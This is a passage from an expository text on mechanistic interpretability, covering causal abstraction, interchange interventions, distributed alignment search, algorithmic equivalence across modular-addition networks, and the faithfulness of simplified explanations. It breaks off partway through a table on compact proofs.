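In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare this abstract algorithm to a standard graph search algorithm, which programmers can write with different data structures.

Their model is the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when we divide it by 7, and 10 when we divide it by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then combining the results.

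Since 59 is prime, a network can't split the problem up exactly, but it can do something similar with circles. In Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, neighbouring numbers on the circle with frequency 17 differ by 7. If the answer is 10, this circle gives the highest score to 10, followed by 3 and 17. On the circle with frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, so 30 and 49 get the next-highest scores after 10. On the circle with frequency 44, 6 and 14 do. Each circle leaves several plausible answers, but only 10 scores high on all three, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores. According to McCracken and colleagues, all the networks do this, however they compute the score for each circle.

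They also prove that a network needs few circles. If it uses m randomly chosen frequencies to add modulo n, and its score for each answer is a sum of m cosines, then the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and seven for n = 590. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found roughly this growth in ordinary transformers, constant-attention transformers and simpler networks. They could also replace the first-layer units with pure sine waves and keep 100% accuracy. The abstract algorithm is specific enough to exclude some networks. Those with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about n/2 frequencies, or 29 when n is 59.

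This growth is a partial answer to Kim, because it holds across networks with different internal arrangements and follows from what they share. The weakness on nearly opposite pairs doesn't hold across these networks in the same way. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

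A later paper from much of the same group goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock procedure is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice. They start from the finding that a unit in the first layer after attention receives approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are constants for that unit. If φ = ψ, this equals

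(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ,

so the unit has access only to the sum of the two embeddings, as in Pizza. The inputs then form a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the layer receives the positions of a and b separately, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring.

Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ nearly always matched in both kinds of transformer. The group also downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues used as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in what this layer receives from one circle, and both plots were discs. This is strong evidence that the supposed Clock network resembles Pizza at that layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the final scores should depend on a − b in both networks, but this inference fits rather poorly with the 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured.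 The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained to add modulo 31, got between 0.976 and 0.990 on the same measure, so their outputs closely resemble Clock's. That may not identify their algorithm either, because the scores of networks whose inputs form a torus also hardly depend on a − b.

The verdict on Zhong and colleagues' two networks therefore depends on what we compare.

| What the description covers | Are the two networks alike? |
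|---|---|
| Answers to the sums | Yes, or very nearly |
| Several circles that jointly narrow down the answer | Yes (McCracken and colleagues) |
| How far the correct answer's score depends on a − b | No (Zhong and colleagues) |
| What the first layer after attention receives from one circle | Nearly (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
| Weights | No |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count even the torus networks as members of the same family, because flattening a torus in the right way produces the disc. But the flattening also merges all the exactly opposite pairs into one point, which is why the Pizza procedure handles those pairs poorly. This difference is a detail if we want to know how the networks add, and it matters if we want to know which sums they handle poorly.

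### Sameness needs a fixed level

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva turn this into a general claim in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Their experiment uses networks whose algorithms are known in advance. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that all the gaps between neighbours are equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. (Taken literally, the gap check also accepts a list of ten identical numbers.) The other two procedures look for repeats without sorting, for example by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count occurs twice.

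Sun and Toneva compiled each procedure into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it with the same algorithm but different sizes and weights. This gave 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate. They then tested whether they could tell from activations alone which networks share an algorithm. For a pair of networks, the test makes an altered copy of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own copy or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation nearly converts one into the other. The score is 0 if a network's own copy is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the test can't distinguish the two networks.

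Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting ones, so the activations reflect degrees of similarity between algorithms. On language models that had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

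Sun and Toneva also define interpretive compression, a measure of how much an explanation leaves open. It is the largest distance between the internal states of any two networks that count as implementing the explanation. If the explanation is the entire circuit, and we allow only one way of matching it to a network, then only that circuit implements it and the compression is zero. If the explanation mentions only inputs and outputs, every circuit that computes the function implements it and the compression is as large as possible. The explanation "compares pairs" is in between, since it covers the network that detects difference and the one that detects agreement, but not one that counts ones.

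We have to choose a level of description before we can usefully say that two networks run the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove that if a match at some level is enough, then any two networks with the same outputs on a task run the same algorithm, even if one counts ones and the other compares pairs. This is because their descriptions are identical when we describe each network by its input and output alone. Looking for a common lower-level description doesn't help either. We can build a third network that runs both of the originals side by side and averages their outputs, and each original is then a correct higher-level description of part of it.

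The proof doesn't identify the right level, which in Sun and Toneva's test depends on which parts the experimenter chooses to change when making the variants. But the proof does clarify the dispute over Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues' description makes predictions about frequencies and units that could have failed, so it isn't the empty description that every pair of equivalent networks shares. They are right that the networks run the same algorithm at the level of their description, but the networks can still differ in how each circle combines a and b.

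### Thirty networks with perfect accuracy

Networks can also differ while sharing both an algorithm and an architecture. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to read a string of zeros and ones and track its parity, meaning whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then ran each network on two strings, copied the activations of some hidden units from one run into the other, and checked whether the output followed the copied parity. They did this for every possible set of hidden units and defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time. The circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

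Some of this variation comes from the cutoff. A network whose best pair of units works 91% of the time can have a circuit of two units, while one whose best pair works 89% of the time needs at least three, even though the two networks might be almost the same. He, Wu and colleagues are aware of this. With a cutoff of 95%, one language model's circuit went from two attention heads to three and back during the second half of its training. The exact counts are therefore less meaningful than they seem, but the underlying success rates still differ between networks that behave identically.

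"It stores the current parity and flips it at every 1" is a natural description of all 30 networks. The experiments directly support the part about storage, since a set of at most four units carries the parity in each network. The description doesn't specify which units these are or how many there are, but this doesn't make it unfaithful, because it makes no claim about the units that could be false. It would be a mistake to read such a claim into it, for example by finding two units that carry the parity in one network and assuming that two will be enough in the next. Someone who wants to overwrite the parity in all 30 networks knows from the description what to look for, but has to search for the units in each network separately.

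## Faithfulness as a relation between a description, a network and a map

When we first tested the pair-comparison algorithm, we overwrote two hidden units with (0,0) and described this as setting B1 to 1. The network has no part labelled B1, so the test relied on a decision about which units to treat as B1 and how to read their activations. With a different decision, the same network could have failed. The theory of causal abstraction makes these decisions explicit. Researchers in causal modelling developed it to work out when a detailed model and a simpler one describe the same system, and interpretability researchers have adopted it as an account of when a network carries out an algorithm.

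### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. The pair-comparison algorithm is a causal model with seven variables: the four inputs, B1, B2 and C. B1, B2 and C have the same mechanism, which returns 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The network is also a causal model. It has thirteen variables, one for each unit, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums followed by ReLU.

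A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B2 to 1, for example, x3 and x4 no longer affect it, but C still depends on it as before. Running a model on an input is also a hard intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant comes from another run of the same model. We run the model on one input, called the source, and record the value of some variable. Then we run it on another input, called the base, while holding that variable at the recorded value. Many interpretability researchers call this activation patching. The first test of B1 was an interchange intervention with (1,0,0,1) as the base, and any input whose first two values are equal could have been the source.

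### When two models describe the same system

Two causal models of one system should agree about the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail with an example about heart disease. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned people diets that changed it. Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. On the account the paper uses, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore increase total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, so a model that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol alone can't be correct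 about both diets.

Feature a in the pair-comparison network is also a sum, of the first two hidden units, but it doesn't cause the same problem. The first two rows of W2 are identical, so the next layer's response depends on those units only through their sum. We can tell that this sum makes a good variable and the other doesn't only by looking at how later layers use the units.

To state the general condition, we need two maps. The first, τ (tau), translates states of the low-level model L into states of the high-level model H, where a state is a value for every variable. This is the abstraction map. The second, ω (omega), translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The models agree if

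τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. Here L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, and Run gives the state that results from running a model. On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. Causal abstraction holds if both routes always lead to the same state.

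Rubenstein and colleagues called this relation an exact transformation. Their models include chance, so they compared probability distributions instead of single states. They required ω to preserve order, so if one intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their translations. They also allowed a model to have a limited list of interventions. In one example, a room has two light bulbs and a window without curtains. Nobody can reach the light switch, but people can remove the bulbs. The model covers removing either bulb or both, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a view about what would happen if the room were dark at noon.

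Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in 2019. Their version, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) restate it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, derives ω from τ, which removes one way of rigging the match. Its strong form also requires every intervention on the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) then adapted the theory to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*, whose 2025 journal version is the paper with the network that compares shapes. They left out probability, since the networks they study are deterministic, and allowed a wider class of interventions. A hard intervention replaces a unit's whole mechanism, so it can't change one quantity while leaving alone another that the same units carry. Some of the more general interventions, which edit a mechanism instead of replacing it, can change one quantity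 and leave the other alone.

### The condition on the pair-comparison network

Take (1,1,0,0) as the base and (1,0,0,0) as the source, and intervene on B1.

| | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no intervention | First hidden layer (0,0,0,0), output 0: yes | B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1: yes |
| Value from the source | First two hidden units are (1,0) | B1 = 0 |
| Base, with that value | Hidden layers (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), output 0.01: no | B1 = 0, B2 = 1, C = 0: no |

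To check the condition, we translate the network's final state. The inputs stay as they are. The first two hidden units are unequal, so B1 is 0, and the next two are equal, so B2 is 1. The output is above 0, so C is 0. This matches the state the algorithm reached separately. In both models, the intervention is meant to make B1 conflict with the inputs, since x1 and x2 are still equal.

One successful intervention doesn't prove much, but here we can check every case. When the inputs are zeros and ones, each pair of first-layer units can only be (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), so interchange interventions can put the first hidden layer into only nine states. The rest of the network depends only on a and b, which are each 0 or 1 in all nine states. The output is 0 if a and b are equal and 0.01 if they are not, which matches how C depends on B1 and B2. The version with three shapes has 81 inputs and 531,441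 ways of combining a base with two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks the condition for that version.

The restriction to interchange interventions matters because the rule for reading B1, which checks whether two units are equal, can also be applied to activations that no input produces, where it can predict the wrong output. Suppose we set the first two units to (1,1) on the base (1,1,0,0). They are equal, so B1 should be 1 and the answer should be yes. But a is now 2, so the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no.

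We could repair this by reading B1 as 1 only when both units are 0. But if we set the units to (300,0), no value of B1 fits. The network then outputs "no" whether or not the second pair is equal, while in the algorithm changing B2 always changes C. The algorithm therefore fits the network only if we don't map such activations to any value of B1. Beckers and Halpern required maps to be defined on every value. Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps, and for interchange interventions they leave the map undefined on hidden activations that no input produces.

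This restriction seems reasonable if we want to know how the network handles its inputs. It is less suitable if we plan to steer the model by pushing its activations to unusual values, because the explanation no longer applies to those values.

### Grouping units

The match between the pair-comparison network and its algorithm is a constructive abstraction. In this kind of causal abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups don't overlap, and a separate map for each group determines the high-level variable's value. One further group can contain low-level variables that correspond to no high-level variable.

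In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that any such match breaks down into three steps. On this network, we first drop the four units of the second hidden layer and connect the first hidden layer directly to the output. Then we merge the first two remaining hidden units into one variable, whose values are pairs of numbers, and do the same with the other two. Finally, we merge values, so that (1,0) and (0,1) both become 0 and (0,0) becomes 1.

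This helps with two difficulties from our first comparison of the four descriptions. A constructive abstraction can skip a layer as long as the remaining variables still predict each other correctly, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer definition seemed to rule this out. Setting the second unit of the second hidden layer to 0 can change the answer, but this isn't a counterexample to the algorithm because ω doesn't translate that intervention. It would be a counterexample to a circuit that included the unit and got its role wrong.

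### Rotating the space first

Grouping works on the pair-comparison network because its designers gave each variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a smaller network to show what can go wrong otherwise. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the point (x1, x2) by 20 degrees, so its two hidden units hold

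h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm has one variable that copies the first input and another that copies the second, and it answers "true" if both are 1.

Suppose we match the first variable with h1 and the second with h2. We take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, and replace the first variable's base value with its source value. In the algorithm, both variables are now 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94. They add up to only 1.54, so the answer is "false" and the match fails.

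Now we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees before intervening. The new coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. We replace the first coordinate with its value from the source, rotate forward again and run the rest of the network. The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". The hidden state encodes the two inputs separately, but in directions that don't line up with the network's units.

Such a rotation is a translation, a one-to-one re-description of a model's states. Unlike grouping, a translation loses no information, because it is one-to-one. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues use both operations to define implementation. A system implements an algorithm if we can translate the system's states and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result.

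Mapping the trained pair-comparison network to its description required both operations, rotating a hidden layer and then grouping. A researcher who had tried only groups of units would have wrongly concluded, because of the choice of coordinates, that the network doesn't compare pairs.

More elaborate translations are harder to accept. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 otherwise. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2, so nothing depends on D1. Yet this circuit translates into the pair-comparison algorithm if we let B1 be D1 and let B2 be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. To set B1 to 0, we then have to set D1 to 0 and also rewire D2 so that it is 1 exactly when x3 and x4 differ. Many people would say that this circuit does not really compare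 the results for the two pairs, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this intuition. Their definition therefore leaves open which class of translations to permit. A claim of faithfulness that permits only rotations is stronger than one that permits any translation.

### Measuring the match and searching for the map

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. IIA is less strict than the condition, which compares every variable and not just the output. If the source is always the same as the base, the interventions change nothing, and IIA reduces to behavioural faithfulness.

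The pair-comparison network has sixteen possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of a base and a source. If we match B1 with the first two hidden units, the network and the algorithm agree on all 256, so the IIA is 100%. If we match B1 with the first unit alone, they agree on only 176, or 69%. For example, with (0,0,0,0) as the base and (0,1,0,0) as the source, the first unit is 0 in both runs, so swapping it does nothing, although B1 should change. Only the map differs between the 100% and 69% results. A low IIA can therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher chose the wrong map.

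Trying every possible map is impractical. Even without rotations, there are about 43 million ways to assign each unit in a layer of sixteen to B1, to B2 or to neither. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation by gradual adjustment instead, much as training finds weights. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. The procedure then repeats these steps:

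1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the activations of the chosen layer in both runs.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to a variable from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. On the trained pair-comparison network, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%.

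Geiger and colleagues also got 100% with a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the first of the two differing words implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the directions that DAS had found into a representation of the first word and a representation of the second, so the model was storing both words there and hadn't yet encoded the relation between them. In the pair-comparison network, they could not split the representation of "these two are equal" into representations of the two objects.

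The entailment variable is still a correct abstraction of the language model, because the two words together determine its value. But the perfect score does not imply that the model had worked out the relation by that layer. An IIA of 100% supports the claim that these directions have the effects that the variable should have. The directions may also contain other information, which a lower-level description could add without contradicting the algorithm.

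DAS requires the researcher to fix the number of dimensions for each variable in advance. A large model has so many options that searching through them takes a lot of computation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

These methods search for a map that makes the algorithm fit, so a high score on the inputs used in the search is weak evidence. Researchers should at least test the map on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also worry that a variable might exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and they note that this concern becomes more pressing as search tools become more powerful.

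### What a claim of faithfulness has to specify

Saying that an explanation is faithful to a network is incomplete, like saying that a town is 40 kilometres away without saying from where. We must also specify the map, the interventions we permit and the domain, which is the set of inputs and interventions over which the explanation is supposed to hold.

As shown earlier, the pair-comparison algorithm fails only when both distances are above zero and one is more than 199 times the other. This never happens if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, so the algorithm matches the network under every interchange intervention on that domain. Adding 200 to the allowed values makes the description "the network compares pairs" false, because the algorithm then fails on inputs such as (200,0,1,0).

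Although much is left to the researcher, an explanation can still fail once the researcher has made these choices. For example, one could claim that the network compares across the pairs, checking whether x1 = x3 and whether x2 = x4, and answering yes if the two results agree. This explanation sounds as plausible as the true one and gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs.

The base input (0,0,0,0) and the source input (1,1,0,0) refute it. In the base, both comparisons succeed. In the source, x1 and x3 differ, so when we replace the base's value for "x1 = x3" with the source's, one comparison fails while the other still succeeds, and the algorithm's answer changes to no. In the network, both inputs produce only zeros in both hidden layers, so the output remains 0, meaning yes, whichever hidden units we swap. Rotating the hidden layers first doesn't help, because their states are identical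 in the two runs.

This algorithm also does badly on average. If we match "x1 = x3" with the first and third hidden units, which are the ones that x1 and x3 can activate, the network and the algorithm agree on 130 of the 256 combinations. That is an IIA of 51%, about the same as guessing.

Descriptions at the other levels can fail in the same way. At the level of the weights, τ is trivial because the description and the network have the same variables.

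| Level | False claim | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The last two entries of W3 are 0.99 | On (1,0,0,1) the output would be 1.98, but it is 0 |
| Features | The first hidden unit alone holds a | On (0,1,0,0) a is 1, but the unit is at 0 |
| Circuit | a affects the output only through unit 3 of layer 2 | On (1,1,0,0), set the first two hidden units to (1,0) but hold unit 1 of layer 2 at 0: the answer stays yes instead of changing to no |
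| Algorithm | The network compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 | Swapping "x1 = x3" from (1,1,0,0) into (0,0,0,0) leaves the answer at yes |

A high-level explanation can be more faithful than a low-level one. A description of the network's algorithm covers fewer interventions than a list of its weights, but it can be exactly right about the ones it covers, while the list can contain errors.

Geiger and colleagues summarize their position as "no computation without abstraction", a variation on Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". They first offer the principle as a necessary condition, so a network carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some permitted translation. This condition is enough to rule out the comparison across pairs. Later in the paper they lean towards accepting it as sufficient too, at least for a minimal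 notion of implementation, and add that a true claim that a network implements an algorithm in this sense may not explain much.

The necessary condition is easier to defend. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. One assumption is that the hidden layers keep different inputs distinct. The pair-comparison network violates it, since (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) produce the same activations from the first hidden layer onwards. This is why a single intervention could refute the rival algorithm.

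## Leaving detail out and getting it wrong

The pair-comparison algorithm omits most of what happens in its network, but it makes no mistakes as long as every input is 0 or 1. On some other inputs it is wrong. Because omitting detail is different from being wrong, we can distinguish three ways a simple explanation can relate to a network. An abstraction leaves out detail and is exact about the rest; the theory of causal abstraction defines this relation. An approximation is wrong by an amount that we can bound. An idealization contains something that the person offering it knows is false, as when a physicist calculates the path of a ball as if there were no air.

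### The factor of 199

When the inputs can be any real numbers, the algorithm and the network disagree, as noted earlier, if neither of the two distances, a and b, is zero and one is more than 199 times the other. The figure comes from the expression inside the final ReLU. If a is the larger distance, this becomes

(a − b) − 0.99a − 0.99b = 0.01a − 1.99b.

This is positive when a is more than 199 times b, so the network answers no although both pairs are unequal.

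No choice of weight would fix this. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output is 0.01, a correct "no". The right answer changes to "yes" as soon as b rises above 0, but the output falls gradually and reaches 0 only when b is 1/199. A network whose output varies continuously with its inputs can't reproduce this sudden change. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 only moves the limit from 199 to 1,999.

"The network compares pairs" is therefore an abstraction if we claim it only for zeros and ones. If the inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives the wrong answer about 0.67% of the time, so we can offer it as an approximation with that error rate. Someone who knows about the exception but still says the network compares pairs, whatever the numbers, is idealizing. The description in terms of a and b is exact in all three cases, so it is an abstraction in each.

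### Are idealized explanations unfaithful?

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends methods that explain an opaque system by building a simpler model of it. One such method, LIME, fits a linear equation to the system's behaviour over a limited range of inputs. People then use the equation to judge which facts about a person mattered most to the system's decision.

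Critics call the result a rationalization, because the equation uses a very different algorithm from the original system and sometimes gives a different answer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that scientists have not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, and that scientific models often contain deliberate distortions.

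Fleisher accepts both of the critics' observations but denies that they rule out genuine understanding. Idealized models misrepresent their targets, but most philosophers who study understanding agree that people can still learn a great deal from them. Fleisher cites Angela Potochnik's book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), among other sources, for this. Geiger and colleagues cite the same book for the related point that a good explanation suits the goals and limitations of the people who use it. Dissenters think that the false parts of an idealized model only make it convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true parts.

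This seems a reasonable defence of LIME as a source of understanding, but it doesn't make LIME faithful. An equation whose algorithm differs from the system's does not match how the system produces its output, even if it correctly identifies which inputs matter. The critics are right about this, and Fleisher's defence is compatible with it.

Other idealizations do better because what they get wrong is less central. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by treating explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree. On real-valued inputs, the pair-comparison algorithm's two intermediate variables still correspond to the network's hidden units. Only the last step is wrong, and only when one distance is tiny compared with the other. The rule that counts ones makes no errors on zeros and ones, but it gets every intermediate step wrong. So an explanation with known errors in its outputs can be more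 faithful to the mechanism than one with none.

The objection is harder to answer when nobody can say where the false part matters. We can read the exceptions for the pair-comparison network off the formula, but researchers usually have no exact intermediate description of a language model. Calling an explanation of a language model "idealized" may therefore mean only that it is wrong somewhere.

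### Choosing a scale of precision

Vaintrob remarks in *Dmitry’s Koan* (2025) that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the remark. Vaintrob illustrates this with two extremes. Language models learn by reducing their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. A table of which words tend to follow each sequence of two or three words achieves almost all of the reduction in loss between an untrained model and a large language model, but nobody would accept the table as an explanation of the large model. At the other extreme, a complete explanation would have to cover every bit of noise that the weights accumulated during training.

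Vaintrob thinks that requiring an explanation to cover everything that improves the model's predictions still demands too much, because networks can use spare capacity to memorize individual training examples, and each memorized example reduces the loss slightly. Measuring the loss on new text excludes some of these memories but not all. If fans have posted a quotation from an obscure story a few dozen times, it may well appear in both the training text and the new text, so a circuit that memorizes it still counts as useful.

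Vaintrob proposes setting the scale by making the network worse. The researcher chooses a loss somewhat higher than the trained network's, finds random weights close to the trained ones that have this loss, and repeats the interpretability experiment on the resulting network. The search adds noise to the weights and uses training steps to keep the loss from rising too far. This should destroy memorized details first, since they take a lot of information to store and barely improve the loss. If the experiment still gives the same finding, that finding holds at the coarser scale. *Dmitry's Koan* suggests several experiments of this kind but reports no results.

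Loss may be the wrong measure, and Vaintrob thinks better ones probably exist in many contexts. A commenter on *Dmitry's Koan* pointed out that what counts as detail depends on the measure. One way to simplify is to imagine ever smaller models, which lose rare topics but keep the most important parts of the data. Another is to imagine models trained on ever less data, which lose the fine points and exceptions but keep a coarse picture of everything.

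Even for the pair-comparison network, how faithful an explanation appears depends heavily on the measure. Rounding the two weights of −0.99 to −1 changes no output by more than 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 1, but it turns all eight "no" answers on zeros and ones into "yes". The error rate of 0.67% for random numbers is also less impressive than it looks. Two such numbers are practically never equal, so the algorithm always answers yes, and the explanation "the network always answers yes" has exactly the same error rate.

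*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that Vaintrob co-wrote, tries to make the choice less arbitrary. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarser resolution while tracking how much the discarded detail matters. A feature can be relevant at some scales, or to some behaviours, and not others, so anyone simplifying a network should specify the scale, the behaviour to preserve and how much error to tolerate. In physics, the scale is a distance or an energy. Nobody has found the equivalent for neural networks, and Greenspan and colleagues suspect that a natural scale, if there is one, would combine several quantities researchers can already measure.

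### Simplified models on new inputs

A simplification that is exact on one set of inputs can be useless on another. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the pair-comparison network doesn't need units 3 and 4 of its second hidden layer, so they can be removed, leaving |a − b| as the output. For random numbers between 0 and 1, the two distances are practically never equal, so the reduced network always answers no, while the full network answers yes more than 99% of the time.

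Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found milder versions of this in trained networks. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, using twenty bracket types, and tested whether the networks closed each bracket with the right type. They then simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer, keeping only the few directions along which these vectors vary most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

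Friedman and colleagues also tried making each position attend only to its highest-scoring target. This version matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in the training data, where it did slightly better. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original on those strings, rather than underestimating it as with the earlier simplification.

One likely reason is that the directions with the most variation aren't always the ones that matter. In an example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network reduced to two directions could still identify an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until it had at least four directions.

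The results on computer code were more mixed. Friedman and colleagues trained slightly larger networks on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java, especially when the next character was part of a word that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But Java code with unusually deep nesting caused no clear drop in agreement, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a bad simplification.

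In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of their tasks is to decide whether an item's price is between two bounds. They used distributed alignment search to locate the variables of a known algorithm in the model's activations. Then they altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing the currency, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

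Huang and colleagues' best method copies a variable's value from the new prompt into runs on prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the model has probably computed the variable correctly, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right. They scored each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. With the currency changed, their best method scored 0.86, while the best score based on the model's confidence was 0.63. The method came first in eight of ten tests with altered prompts and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%.

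The method had no such advantage when the algorithm was vague. MMLU's multiple-choice questions cover subjects ranging from international law to abstract algebra and have little in common except their format. On unaltered MMLU questions, the method scored 0.785 and the model's confidence scored 0.810. Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted better, but some in early layers predicted poorly despite high accuracy, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

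These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues fitted a simplification to familiar inputs and then used it in place of part of the network. Huang and colleagues kept the whole network and checked whether the simple description still applied to each new input. This check is a more modest use of an explanation and requires running the network many times, but it can detect inputs to which the explanation doesn't apply.

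### Compact proofs

Tests on a sample of inputs can miss exceptions, but a proof can cover every input, and a good explanation can make the proof much shorter. For example, proving that the pair-comparison network is right for all whole numbers from 0 to 199 would take 1.6 billion runs if we checked every input. Since the output depends only on the distances a and b, we can check just the 40,000 combinations of them instead. We hardly need to check even those, because the exception can't occur in this range.

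Nothing is lost here because the description in terms of a and b is exact. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the same thing in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on trained networks, whose explanations are only approximate. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. These networks attend exponentially more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

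Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a calculation of a network's minimum accuracy from its weights with a general argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the calculation has to assume the worst about it. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
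|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
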